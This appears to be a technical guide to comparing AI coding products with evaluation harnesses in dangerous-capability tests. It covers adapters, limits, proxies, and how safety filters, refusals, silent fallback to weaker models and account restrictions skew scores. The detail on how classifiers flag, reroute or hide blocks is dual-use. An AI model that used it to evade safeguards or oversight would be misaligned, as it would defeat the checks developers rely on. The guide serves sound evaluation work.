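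Runs on repaired tasks can still be unfair. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 in Codex at 57.3% on version 2.1, 26 points below the Terminal-Bench team's figure for the same model and product. A difference that large must come mostly from the setup of the runs.

Version 4.0 is the better choice for a frontier model. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the top entry in October was Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at 64.8%, and by late November the best score on version 4.1 was 71.2%. The main drawback is that 66 tasks give a noisy estimate. The benchmark is also expensive, since the full Opus 5.5 run cost about $4,700 and a cross-run needs at least two runs. The October leaderboard lists each model in only one harness, so an evaluator has to run the model in the other harness to get a comparison.

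Leakage is harder to rule out. The tasks are public, and the team can only use a marker string in the data to ask companies not to train on them. It has already removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

### A private suite

Evaluators who write their own tasks can keep them out of training data and set their difficulty near the limit of what the model can do. Scale's benchmark includes a private set of 276 tasks from 18 startups' codebases. In September, the software vendor Morph compared Scale's public and private leaderboards. It found that Muse Spark 1.1 led both but scored about 51.5% on the private tasks, 10 points lower than on the public ones. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower. The private tasks may have leaked less into training data, but the drop could also be due to harder code.

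Keeping tasks private does not improve the grading, and it leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Grading errors turned up in SWE-bench Verified even though three experts had reviewed every task before its release, and they also turned up in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The Terminal-Bench team's checks are worth copying. Before accepting a task, the team runs the reference solution, a strong agent that tries to solve the task honestly, and another that tries to cheat.

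Running private tasks through a commercial product also sends them to the developer, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not train on them. It is easier to use recent public work. For example, Senior SWE-bench draws on code changes that projects accepted after February 2026, according to Snorkel AI. These tasks will no longer be new to models once developers train on more recent data.

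### Likeness to the dangerous tasks

Even on a set that meets all these requirements, a tie may not carry over to a task such as breaking into a network.

Many SWE-bench Verified tasks may be too short for comparing how well two harnesses summarise old steps, because a run may end before it fills the model's context. About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and in the largest time bracket the original fix averages 14 changed lines. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 5.5 used about 270,000 tokens per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 8 billion tokens in total, or about 24 million per attempt if there were the usual five attempts at each task. FrontierSWE's problems are longer still, at 20 hours each, but there are only 17 of them.

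Different tasks also need different tools. A reliable file editor helps with code repairs but matters much less for attacking a server, where the agent may need to keep several live sessions open and wait for slow scans. A biology task may depend on searching the literature or handling large data files. Even within programming, the harness that does better at repairing a repository can do worse at solving contest problems.

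A mixed task set partly solves this problem. Terminal-Bench 3.0 already spans seven domains, and agents submit formal proofs, engineering drawings and scientific analyses as well as code. An evaluator can add harmless stand-ins that place the same demands on the harness as the dangerous tasks. A stand-in for network intrusion might have the agent diagnose a fault across several connected machines, with slow commands and misleading logs. This would test how the harness handles live sessions and long waits without requiring an attack.

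For biology, the closest published example is probably Anthropic's BioMysteryBench. The agent gets raw data and a command line, and has to work out, for example, which gene researchers disabled or which virus infected a sample. Mythos 5 solved 83.9% of the problems that human experts could solve and 46.1% of those they could not, so scores on the harder group could still rise a lot. But Anthropic designed the test to measure useful research skills and has not shown that it predicts performance on dangerous tasks. Anthropic also published no score for Fable 5, the version with the full safety filters, so it is unclear how many of the problems a customer's product would attempt.

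Evaluators should report scores on a mixed set separately for each type of task. If the product leads by 10 points on repairs and trails by 10 on data analysis, an equally weighted average shows a tie, and the evaluator would miss the evaluation harness's weakness on repairs. An evaluator with unfiltered access can also check the stand-ins by running a few of the dangerous tasks in both harnesses and seeing whether the gap is similar to the one on the stand-ins.

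## Running a product agent in a test environment under comparable conditions

Customers run Claude Code and Codex on their own computers, where they can answer the product's questions or approve risky commands. In a cross-run, the product has to work alone in a container, and the same script has to grade its result and the evaluation harness's. An adapter is the code that connects the product to the tasks and the grading script. Faults in an adapter usually lower the product's score, which makes the evaluation harness look better than it is.

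Few evaluators need to write their own adapter. Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, includes adapters for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and also runs mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script, so the same task works with any of these harnesses. The example command in Terminal-Bench's *Run* starts Claude Code with the option `-a claude-code`. Changing that option to `-a terminus-2` runs the same tasks through Terminus 2 for comparison.

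Meridian Labs' Inspect SWE does the same job within Inspect, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Tidyverse, which maintains software for the R programming language, offers a package that uses Inspect SWE to compare Claude Code and Codex with a user's own harness under one scorer. Defaults change often, so an evaluator should check the Inspect SWE defaults described below against the installed version. Those defaults date from March to May, while the release listed in Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026) dates from 19 November.

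### Installing a fixed version

According to Harbor's *Agents*, Harbor installs most agents inside the task's container and starts them in headless mode, without an interactive screen. Terminus 2 is an exception and runs in a separate process outside the container. Like Harbor, Inspect SWE puts the product inside the container.

By default, Inspect SWE uses any copy of the product it finds in the test environment and otherwise downloads a current one, so two runs a week apart may test different versions. Specifying an exact version number prevents this. Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* notes that the package keeps only the five most recent downloads, so anyone who may need to repeat the comparison should store the program file elsewhere.

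The version that works best with the adapter may not be the one customers use. In October 2025, Meridian Labs (2026) held Codex at version 0.44.0 because later versions included a file-editing tool that Inspect could not yet handle. A cross-run with the default settings during the nine days before support arrived would have tested Codex without a tool that its customers were using. In January 2026, Meridian Labs set Claude Code's default to version 2.1.3 to avoid a bug in how other versions compacted the history when requests went through an intermediate server. Most customers connect directly and would probably never have encountered the bug.

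Codex also has a model profile setting, which is easy to overlook. Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI* describes how this profile determines the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request). The profile defaults to gpt-5-codex, a 2025 model. An evaluator testing a newer model should choose the matching profile, because the prompts differ in substance. For example, GPT-5.1's prompt includes instructions for using Codex's planning tool, and the gpt-5-codex prompt does not.

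### Running without a user

A model in a product built for conversation may stop to ask the user a question. In the leap-year task, it might notice that the library also mishandles the year 1900, ask whether to fix that too, and end its turn. A customer would reply in seconds, but in headless mode nobody replies, so the run ends and the grading script tests an unchanged library. Terminus 2 never asks for user input, so it doesn't fail tasks this way.

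The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the task telling the model to finish without asking for input. Harbor allows such small changes when someone converts a benchmark to its format, as long as both the original and the converted version use the same wording. The same rule makes sense for a cross-run, because an extra sentence given only to the product could help it in other ways, such as by making the model more persistent.

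The model may also stop early to present a plan or a partial fix for review. Inspect SWE can resume a session with a new message, so the evaluator could send a fixed reply such as "Continue until the task is complete", as long as the evaluation harness gets the same reply in the same situation. Inspect SWE's `attempts` option is less suitable because it gives the agent several scored attempts at a task, which is an advantage unless the evaluation harness gets them too.

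Permission prompts cause a different problem. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a product that starts with network access off, a sandbox that usually confines it to the current folder, and a policy on when it must stop and ask for approval. With no user to respond, a request for approval can only fail or wait, so Inspect SWE turns off products' permission prompts and sandboxes by default, as UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* explains, and relies on the container for isolation. It also closes the program's input so that the program does not hang waiting for a typed answer. These settings differ from the product's defaults, but leaving the restrictions on would handicap the product against a harness that can write anywhere in the container.

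Retries need to match as well. Since March 2026, Inspect SWE has by default retried Claude Code up to three times after a crash and up to three times after a refusal. The Codex adapter retries refusals only if the evaluator enables this. An evaluation harness that isn't retried after a crash is at a disadvantage unrelated to its design.

Harbor can also simulate a user by having a second model receive the task and explain it to the product in conversation, which is closer to how customers work. This feature currently supports Claude Code and Gemini CLI. But the second model may contribute ideas of its own, so the score would measure the product and the second model together. Simulated-user runs are therefore better as a supplementary test than as the product runs in a cross-run.

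Reading the last message of each failed run takes little effort and shows how often the agent stopped to ask a question that no user was there to answer. If 6 of 100 attempts end this way, the product's score could be up to 6 points too low, which is more than its average lead over Terminus 2 in the Anthropic and OpenAI pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Routing the model's calls

A product agent normally sends its requests straight to its developer's servers. Routing them through a proxy instead lets an evaluator ensure that both harnesses use the same model, record every call, and keep the API keys out of the container, where the model could read them.

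Inspect does this with a proxy, a small relay program inside the container. Inspect SWE sets the product's server address to the proxy's, and the proxy passes each request to Inspect. Inspect runs outside the container, calls the model and sends back the answer. The product works as usual, but Inspect alters some of its requests before they reach the model, and a few of these changes can affect a score.

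By default, Inspect ignores the product's values for reasoning effort, temperature and maximum reply length, and uses the evaluator's. UK AISI gives the sensible reason that the product's values are meant for the model named in its configuration, which may not be the model that answers. An evaluator who wants the product's values has to switch on `forward_generation_config` and leave the same settings blank in Inspect, because Inspect's values take precedence.

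Inspect also drops nearly all request headers, including the one that turns on Anthropic's beta features. A product that relies on a beta feature to manage its history loses that feature unless the evaluator lists it as permitted, and the only sign of the loss may be a line in the log.

Many products use more than one model. Claude Code makes background calls to a smaller model, and Inspect sends these to the model under test unless the evaluator maps the model names to other models. Harbor also points all the model names at one model when Claude Code's requests go to a custom address. The background calls then run on a stronger and more expensive model than they do for customers. Inspect's transcript records which model the product requested, so the evaluator can count these substitutions.

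Tasks that supply their own tools, such as a database search that runs outside the container, need another check. With most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a short program that calls these tools. By default, Inspect runs a supplied tool only when the model requested it directly, so it denies all of these calls. The run continues, and Codex gets a low score on tasks it had no way to solve. To allow the calls, the evaluator has to set `require_proposal=False` for each group of tools.

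Inspect records model calls directly, but it relies on the product's own account of the commands the product runs inside the container. UK AISI recommends using one of Inspect's own harnesses when a test needs a reliable record of tool calls, for example because the model might tamper with the evidence. For a dangerous-capability test, this is a reason to use the product to check the evaluation harness, not to replace it.

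### Collecting and grading the work

An experiment in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) shows how much can go wrong when connecting an agent to a test environment. It connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to SWE-bench tasks in two ways, both using the model GLM 5.1. The minimal adapter put OpenClaw in the task's container, sent it the task and required it to write out a patch as text, listing the changed lines in a strict format. With this adapter, the model solved 19.3% of the tasks. Many patches were unusable because of a wrong line number, a faulty header or a missing line break at the end.

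The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and used Git to produce the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of patches now failed to apply, and the score rose to 71.2%. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, quote the two scores as 19.1% and 73.4%. On either set of figures, the adapter raised the score by more than 50 points with the same model and harness.

The product should therefore edit files in place, and the adapter should collect the changes. A plain `git diff` leaves out newly created files, so the adapter has to add them to Git's index first. Otherwise, a correct repair that puts the leap-year rule in a new file would fail.

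By default, Harbor runs the tests in the container where the agent worked, with everything the agent installed or left running. A task can instead specify a separate grading container, which receives only the files the task lists. This is safer for a cross-run because leftovers from one harness cannot affect the tests, but a file missing from the list never reaches the grader. If Harbor cannot collect a file, it does not fail the run but notes the problem in a separate record, which the evaluator has to check.

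Separate grading containers also make grading mistakes easier to fix. If an evaluator corrects a faulty test, Harbor can regrade the finished runs from both harnesses without running the model again, as long as it saved all the files the new test needs.

By default, Harbor counts a missing score as zero when averaging. A product agent that crashed on 8 of 100 tasks would get the same score as one that finished those 8 and got them wrong. Before comparing averages, the evaluator should count the attempts that ended without a grade, for both the product agent and the evaluation harness, and find out why they did.

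Two quick tests catch many of these faults. The first is to run a task's reference solution in Harbor. If the solution fails, the task or its grading is broken. This doesn't test the product's adapter, so the evaluator can also run a handful of tasks so easy that the model should pass them all, including one that requires creating a new file.

### As shipped or under equal limits

"Comparable conditions" can mean two things. An as-shipped comparison shows how well the product performs with the settings customers get, and whether the evaluation fell short of that. A comparison under equal limits tests whether one harness makes better use of the same model and resources.

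Suppose an evaluation reported a pass rate of 54% with the model at medium reasoning effort, and the product scores 62% at high effort, its default. The evaluation has underestimated the model by 8 points. When the evaluator reruns the harness at high effort, it scores 61%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the effort setting, which is easy to change, and only one point can be attributed to the harness. An evaluator who compared the two only at high effort would have approved of the harness without learning that the published result was 8 points too low.

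To support an argument that a model is unable to do a task, evaluators should first compare the product agent as shipped with the evaluation harness, configured exactly as it was for the reported result. If there is a gap, comparing the two under equal limits then helps explain it.

| Setting | Product as shipped | Both harnesses under equal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same exact version on both sides | Same exact version on both sides |
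| Reasoning effort | Product's default, or the highest level customers can choose | Same level on both sides |
| Models for background calls and subagents | Product's own choice | Model under test for every call |
| Tokens | Limit that runs rarely reach | Same total, counted the same way |
| Steps | Limit that only stops endless loops | Limit that only stops endless loops |
| Time | Limit that runs rarely reach | Same limit, set high |
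| Network and web search | What customers have, unless the answers are online | Same access on both sides |
| Processor and memory | Same machine type, with room to spare | Same machine type, with room to spare |
| Prompts, tools, history handling, use of subagents | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The features in the last row matter because they make up the harness. An evaluator who turns off subagents for fairness, or replaces the product's system prompt with a neutral one, is no longer testing the product. Reduced modes, such as the "bare" mode Anthropic used for its own Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores, may also differ from what a customer gets from the full version.

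### Effort and tokens

If an evaluator doesn't set the reasoning effort, Harbor lets each harness use its own default, so the same command may run the model at a different effort level when only the harness name changes. Epoch AI found that some agent tools fix the effort level or adjust it during a run in ways that an evaluator can neither correct nor see. In those cases, the evaluator can only report that the effort was unknown.

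A step limit is a poor way to equalise two harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent one step is usually one bash command, while in Claude Code one step can start a subagent that takes dozens of steps of its own. A limit on total tokens is fairer if it counts the tokens used by subagents and background calls.

Counting total tokens also biases the comparison, against products that send long prompts. If a product sends 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, 100 requests use 2 million tokens before the task itself adds any. Providers cache the repeated part and charge much less for it, so a budget in dollars would penalise the product less than one in raw tokens. The evaluator has to use the same unit for both harnesses.

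Token counts are easy to get wrong because software kits report cached tokens differently. Suppose a request contains 100,000 tokens, of which 90,000 come from the cache. One kit reports 100,000 input tokens and 90,000 cached tokens, including the cached tokens in both fields. Another reports 10,000 input tokens and 90,000 cached tokens. A script that adds the two fields gets the right total for the second kit but 190,000 for the first.

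Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, had to withdraw his first cost results because of an error of this kind. His software applied one kit's convention to all three harnesses in the study and recorded costs for one of them that were roughly five to eight times too high. He recalculated everything from the raw per-turn records. In a cross-run with a token budget, the same mistake would do more harm, because it would stop one harness long before the other and lower its score. Counting tokens at the proxy, from the model provider's records, avoids relying on the harness's totals.

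### Time

Arjmandi's study also shows that counting every timed-out run as a failure can miss successes. The study stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever the agent had produced by then. Of the 81 runs stopped at the limit, 22 already had a patch that passed the tests.

A model may have fixed the fault and still be running extra tests or writing a summary when time runs out. For a capability test, the evaluator should grade the files as they are at the time limit, because the test measures whether the model can do the work. Whether the agent finished by itself is worth reporting separately. Both harnesses need the same rule, since otherwise one that submits early would have an advantage over one that keeps checking.

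Clock time also depends on things outside the harness, such as how busy the provider's servers are. Running the two halves at the same time of day, or mixing their attempts in one queue, reduces this problem. Hidden timers also need checking. Until April 2026, Inspect SWE left Codex's limit on a streamed reply at its default of five minutes, and Meridian Labs then raised it to an hour. A model that thinks for a long time before each action could hit the five-minute limit even when the evaluator had allowed plenty of time for the whole task.

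### Processor and memory

Machine resources can change a score as much as switching harnesses can. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01). Anthropic tested six configurations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Extra resources mainly prevented failures such as crashes, up to about three times what a task specified. Beyond that, they helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

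The gain beyond three times complicates a cross-run, because there may be no neutral amount of memory. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with ample spare capacity, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. An evaluator can do the same on a sample of tasks, using whichever harness needs more capacity.

Claude Code takes up memory in the container and Terminus 2 does not, so containers of equal size can leave different amounts of memory for the task. If the container has 2,048 MB and Claude Code needs 500 MB, the task has about 1,550 MB in the Claude Code half of the cross-run and the full 2,048 MB in the Terminus 2 half. The evaluator can correct for this by giving both agents far more memory than they need.

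The same task file may also behave differently on different machines. Harbor's `auto` policy lets each cloud provider decide how to apply a stated memory size. One provider may reserve that amount but let a run exceed it, while another may treat it as a limit and end any process that exceeds it. The product agent and evaluation harness runs should use the same provider and an explicit policy.

### Network and web search

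A product installed in the test environment must be able to reach the model's server throughout the run, and it may need wider network access during installation. Harbor can allow open access while it installs Claude Code, then restrict access to Anthropic's API while the model works. Some container providers cannot change network rules during a run, so Harbor rejects the task on those providers instead of running it with weaker restrictions.

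Web access can ruin a comparison on public tasks. When Liu and Han allowed it in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model's server.

Cursor reran SWE-bench Multilingual with network access restricted and the projects' Git history hidden until grading. Scores under the usual and stricter conditions differed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark as a way around the problem, but the direction of the result agrees with Liu and Han's experience. Evaluators can't assume that a leak that hardly affected an older model will have as little effect on the next one.

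The worst leak in a cross-run is one that only one harness can use. Web search can cause this even when the container has no network, because the search runs on the model provider's servers. UK AISI designed Inspect to withhold such tools unless the evaluator grants them, but most Inspect SWE agents have web search enabled by default. A product could then look up the fix while the evaluation harness, in an equally isolated container, could not. The evaluator can disable the product's search tool by name.

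Turning search off removes a capability that customers have and that someone who meant harm would also have. On private tasks, or tasks too new to have published answers, the as-shipped run should keep web search. If the product agent scores higher on those tasks and the evaluation harness has no search, the remedy may be to add search to the harness rather than redesign it.

### What a report should state

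A reader needs the following for each half of the cross-run:

- the exact model version, and the provider or address that served it
- the harness version, the adapter and its version, and the system-prompt profile if there is one
- whether the comparison was as shipped or under equal limits, and every setting that differed from the product's defaults
- reasoning effort, temperature and maximum reply length, and whether the product or the evaluator set them
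- which models handled background calls and subagents
- limits on tokens, cost and steps, how the count treated cached tokens, and how many runs reached a limit
- the time limit, any shorter limit on single replies, and whether the grader scored the work of stopped runs
- processor, memory, cloud provider, and whether the stated memory was a reservation or a ceiling
- network rules during installation, work and grading, access to web search, and whether the Git history was visible
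- permission and sandbox settings, any wording added to the task, and any automatic replies
- how many times the adapter retried crashes and refusals, and how many attempts ended without a grade
- how the adapter collected the changed files, and whether grading took place in a separate container
- the number of attempts per task, and the dates of the runs

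## Handling a product's safety filters, refusals and account restrictions

A product agent sometimes fails a task because a safeguard stopped it, even though the model could have done the work. That failure matters to a customer, but it is not evidence for an inability argument, which concerns what the model can do without safeguards. Evaluators often run dangerous-capability tests on a model with its filters removed. If they then compare the result with the ordinary product's, the filters lower only the product's score, and a weak evaluation harness can look as good as the product or better.

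Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Claude Code, 4.9 points below the 88.0% that Anthropic measured in mini-SWE-agent for the less filtered Mythos 5. But Fable 5 scored 84.3% in mini-SWE-agent, so the gap is only 1.2 points when both harnesses run the filtered model. That is well within the usual difference between two parties' scores.

### How safeguards stop a run, and what the log shows

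The model itself may refuse a task. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. Often the only sign of a refusal is the model's final message, and the grading script records an ordinary fail. Partial refusals are harder to spot. A model asked to find and exploit a flaw in a test server might describe the flaw but leave out the exploit, which is graded the same fail as not knowing how to write one. Someone has to read the final messages to catch these refusals.

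A safety filter works outside the model and is usually a classifier, a program trained to recognise requests or answers on dangerous subjects. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request, the API returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Monitoring that looks only for errors therefore misses these refusals. In Anthropic's batch service, a refused request is marked "succeeded". In its hosted agent service, according to *Handle streaming refusals*, the turn ends and the session goes idle. The refusal therefore looks much like an agent finishing its work.

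Filter blocks and the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason, according to Anthropic. The response usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", which helps to tell them apart. The category can be empty, in which case the evaluator may not be able to tell which occurred.

Two of the categories can affect tests that have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. "frontier_llm" covers help with developing competing AI models, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it, so a test of AI research ability might too. "reasoning_extraction" covers prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, for instance in a scratchpad or in a "reasoning" field of a tool call. Some simple evaluation harnesses prompt for this before every action, so the filter could block the harness but not the product.

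A request blocked by OpenAI's filters can return the error code `cyber_policy`, sometimes in the middle of a streamed reply, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a second pattern, in which the reply waits for an extra check and never starts if the check fails. An adapter could treat either block as a network fault and retry. The wait can also use up a task's time limit, so that the log shows a timeout. OpenAI applies extra blocks on individual requests to organisations with Zero Data Retention, which limits what OpenAI stores. An evaluator who chose that arrangement to protect a private task suite might therefore see blocks that other customers don't.

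Rerouting is easier to miss because the run continues. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, Codex sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. A notice in the product and the model name in the API log showed the switch. Claude Code similarly rerouted requests from Fable 5. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the disease modeller Mike Famulare reports that his sessions switched to Claude Opus 4.8 on the first turn almost every time, even after a greeting. In headless mode, nobody sees such a notice, so the evaluator records the weaker model's pass or fail under the stronger model's name.

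The reliable way to detect a switch to a fallback model is to compare the model name in every response with the model the harness requested. Anthropic's API marks the point where one model takes over from another, but it can then send the conversation's later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour without a new mark. It recognises the conversation by a fingerprint of its opening text, so a block in the first attempt at a task might also divert the other attempts, which begin with the same text.

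Subagents need the same check because the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool. The main loop can continue on Opus 4.8 while a subagent's blocked call returns nothing. In the transcript, that empty result could look like a search that found nothing.

The test set-up can also change what happens after a block. Anthropic's server-side fallback needs one of the beta headers that Inspect drops by default. A product that relies on this kind of fallback would stop at the block in the test, while customers would get the weaker model's answer. Anthropic has published a test string that triggers a refusal, and sending it through both harnesses before the real runs shows whether each adapter records the block.

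Repeated flags can lead to restrictions on a whole account. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access for one user, or for the entire organisation if its requests do not identify individual users. If this happens at task 41 of 100, the remaining tasks return errors, including the harmless ones, and so does the evaluation harness if it uses the same organisation's account. A milder restriction only slows requests down. In June 2026, OpenAI explained that a high volume of flagged requests could temporarily put extra checks on every request an account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The shorter July version of this explanation, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, leaves out the account-level checks, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

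Account restrictions cause failures that cluster in time, regardless of what the tasks are about. An evaluator who finds such a cluster should resolve the restriction with the developer and repeat the affected attempts.

Fable 5 launched with visible fallback for cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training another model on its answers), but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points to a silent safeguard for language model development. It left no trace that an outsider could have found. Anthropic confirms that this safeguard originally changed the model's capabilities while the model ran, and that it now forwards such requests to a weaker model instead. Before the change, a cross-run on machine-learning tasks could have measured a deliberately weakened model. Evaluators can do little about this except ask the developer. For its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained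 OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, but stated that it had not verified this.

### Harmless tasks that filters block

Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms by setting its classifiers with a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The effect of safety filters depends heavily on the type of task. In Anthropic's tests, they hardly mattered for ordinary code repair, where Fable 5 scored only 0.5 points below Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3 points below it on SWE-bench Pro. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, they interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran both versions of the next model in Claude Code and got 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. That difference of 5.1 points is only about twice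 its standard error. It is still larger than the average lead of about 4 points that Claude Code and Codex had over Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so filters can completely hide a typical harness effect.

Refusals also affected science tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes. Vals AI saw refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

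Those rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company changed Fable 5's biology filters on 7 August 2026 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. An evaluator who ran the product in July and the evaluation harness in late August would have compared them under different filters, even though the model's name stayed the same. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 then began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, and that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

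False positives are probably now more common in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it refuses before any output, because it says it measures few false positives there, but it does not charge for equivalent cybersecurity refusals.

### Scoring a blocked trial

Outside testers scored Fable 5's blocked trials in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback model's answers, so its score combined the two models' results. Vals AI published one score with the fallback answers included and another with every refusal counted as a failure.

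How an evaluator counts interrupted trials can change a score substantially. Anthropic's 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 corresponds to about 375 passes in 445 trials, but Opus 4.8 took over and finished about 93 of those trials after an interruption. The other 352 ran without interruption, so at least 23 of the passes came from trials that Opus 4.8 finished. If Anthropic had counted every interrupted trial as a failure, the score would have been between 63.4% and 79.1%.

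A blended score, which includes trials that another model finished, is right for a customer who wants to know what the product delivers. In an elicitation test, those trials belong with the blocked ones, whether they passed or failed.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks. The product passes 60, fails 28 and is blocked on 12. The evaluation harness, which has unfiltered access, passes 66, so the product seems to be 6 points behind.

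| Tasks | Number | Product passes | Evaluation harness passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocked in the product | 88 | 60 | 57 |
| Blocked in the product | 12 | Unknown (0 to 12) | 9 |
| All | 100 | 60 to 72 | 66 |

Nobody knows how the product would have done on the 12 blocked tasks, so its unfiltered score could lie anywhere from 60% to 72%. If it would have passed *n* of them, its lead over the evaluation harness is

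(60 + *n*) − 66 = *n* − 6 points

The product is ahead if *n* is 7 or more, which is quite possible given that the evaluation harness passed 9 of the 12. On the 88 tasks that both could attempt freely, the order reverses, with the product passing 68.2% and the evaluation harness 64.8%. These figures leave out run-to-run variation, which would widen the range.

Both harnesses need a score on the same 88 tasks. Dropping the 12 blocked tasks from only the product's total would compare 60 out of 88 with 66 out of 100, and the gap would then depend partly on how the evaluation harness did on tasks the product's score leaves out. If the evaluation harness had passed 2 of those 12 instead of 9, its total would have been 59% and the product's apparent lead 9.2 points, even though the lead on the shared tasks would still have been 3.4 points.

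METR had a related problem when it measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure" because it had looked for faults only among failed runs. But dropping the same tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so the ratio between the two models' estimates barely changed.

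The 88 tasks are still not a fair sample of the 100. Filters select by subject, so the blocked tasks will mostly involve security or biology, where evidence matters most to an inability argument. Filters may also block successful runs more often, since a run that writes a working exploit contains more that could trigger them than one that fails early. If each task has five attempts and the evaluator drops only the blocked ones, the dropped attempts may be the product's best.

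If a safeguard interrupted any attempt at a task in either harness, it is safer to drop the whole task from both harnesses' results and also report the bounds for the full task set. The evaluator should set this rule before seeing any scores.

### Running both harnesses with and without filters

With enough access, an evaluator can measure the effect of the filters instead of bounding it. The evaluator runs the same tasks in the product and in the evaluation harness, using both the filtered and the unfiltered model in each, which makes four sets of runs. The example might then give the following results.

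| | Filtered model | Unfiltered model | Cost of the filters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 60% | 69% | 9 |
| Evaluation harness | 59% | 66% | 7 |
| Product's lead (points) | 1 | 3 | |

The unfiltered column answers the elicitation question, and there the product leads by 3 points. The original comparison set the filtered product against the unfiltered evaluation harness, which mixes two effects. With *P* for the product, *E* for the evaluation harness, and the subscripts *f* and *u* for filtered and unfiltered:

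*P*ᶠ − *E*ᵘ = (*P*ᵘ − *E*ᵘ) − (*P*ᵘ − *P*ᶠ) = 3 − 9 = −6

The filters can lower scores by different amounts in the product agent and the evaluation harness because they examine different text in each. A product's long instructions and to-do lists might make a request look more like ordinary engineering, or its subagents might send more requests that a filter could flag. If the drops differ a lot, an evaluator cannot correct the product's score by adding back the drop measured in the evaluation harness.

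Three of the four Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are public. The missing score, for Mythos 5 in Claude Code, matters most because it would show directly whether Claude Code elicits more than mini-SWE-agent when the general-release filters apply to neither.

### Authorised access

A developer can run all four combinations on its own models. The combinations an outsider can run depend on which version the developer provides, and "unfiltered" can refer to several degrees of access.

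Anthropic's September 2026 model has three relevant versions. Fable 5.1 has the full filters, Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but more permissive filters, and a "helpful-only" version produced during training has no safeguards. Anthropic's system card describes the Mythos 5.1 it evaluated as having "no safeguards", but also reports that the model still refuses malicious coding requests, so an evaluator who uses Mythos for the unfiltered runs should still check for refusals. Vetted organisations and individuals can get Mythos 5.1 for biology through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and in September Anthropic planned to offer it for security work through a Cyber Verification Program. Outside evaluators engaged by Anthropic may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

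Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on several general models for verified defensive work, but the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. Red, which only businesses can apply for, also reduces refusals on the newest models and gives access to the specialised cyber models, some of which need separate approval. Approved users can turn Daybreak on or off in both Codex and the API, so an organisation with Red could run the same model in each product with Daybreak on and with it off. However, some safeguards remain when Daybreak is on, and the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. The work must also stay within the scope OpenAI approved, on systems the evaluator owns or has permission to test. OpenAI has a separate access programme for the life sciences.

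Even after approval, Daybreak is off by default in Codex. A headless run has to include the setting `daybreak=true`, which requires version 0.163.0 or later of the command-line program. If an evaluator has pinned an older version for compatibility with the adapter, a newer model may run with standard refusals. OpenAI advises checking access with a direct request rather than relying on the list of available models. Keeping the request ID and the exact text of any error makes it easier to resolve a block with OpenAI.

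### What an outsider can conclude without such access

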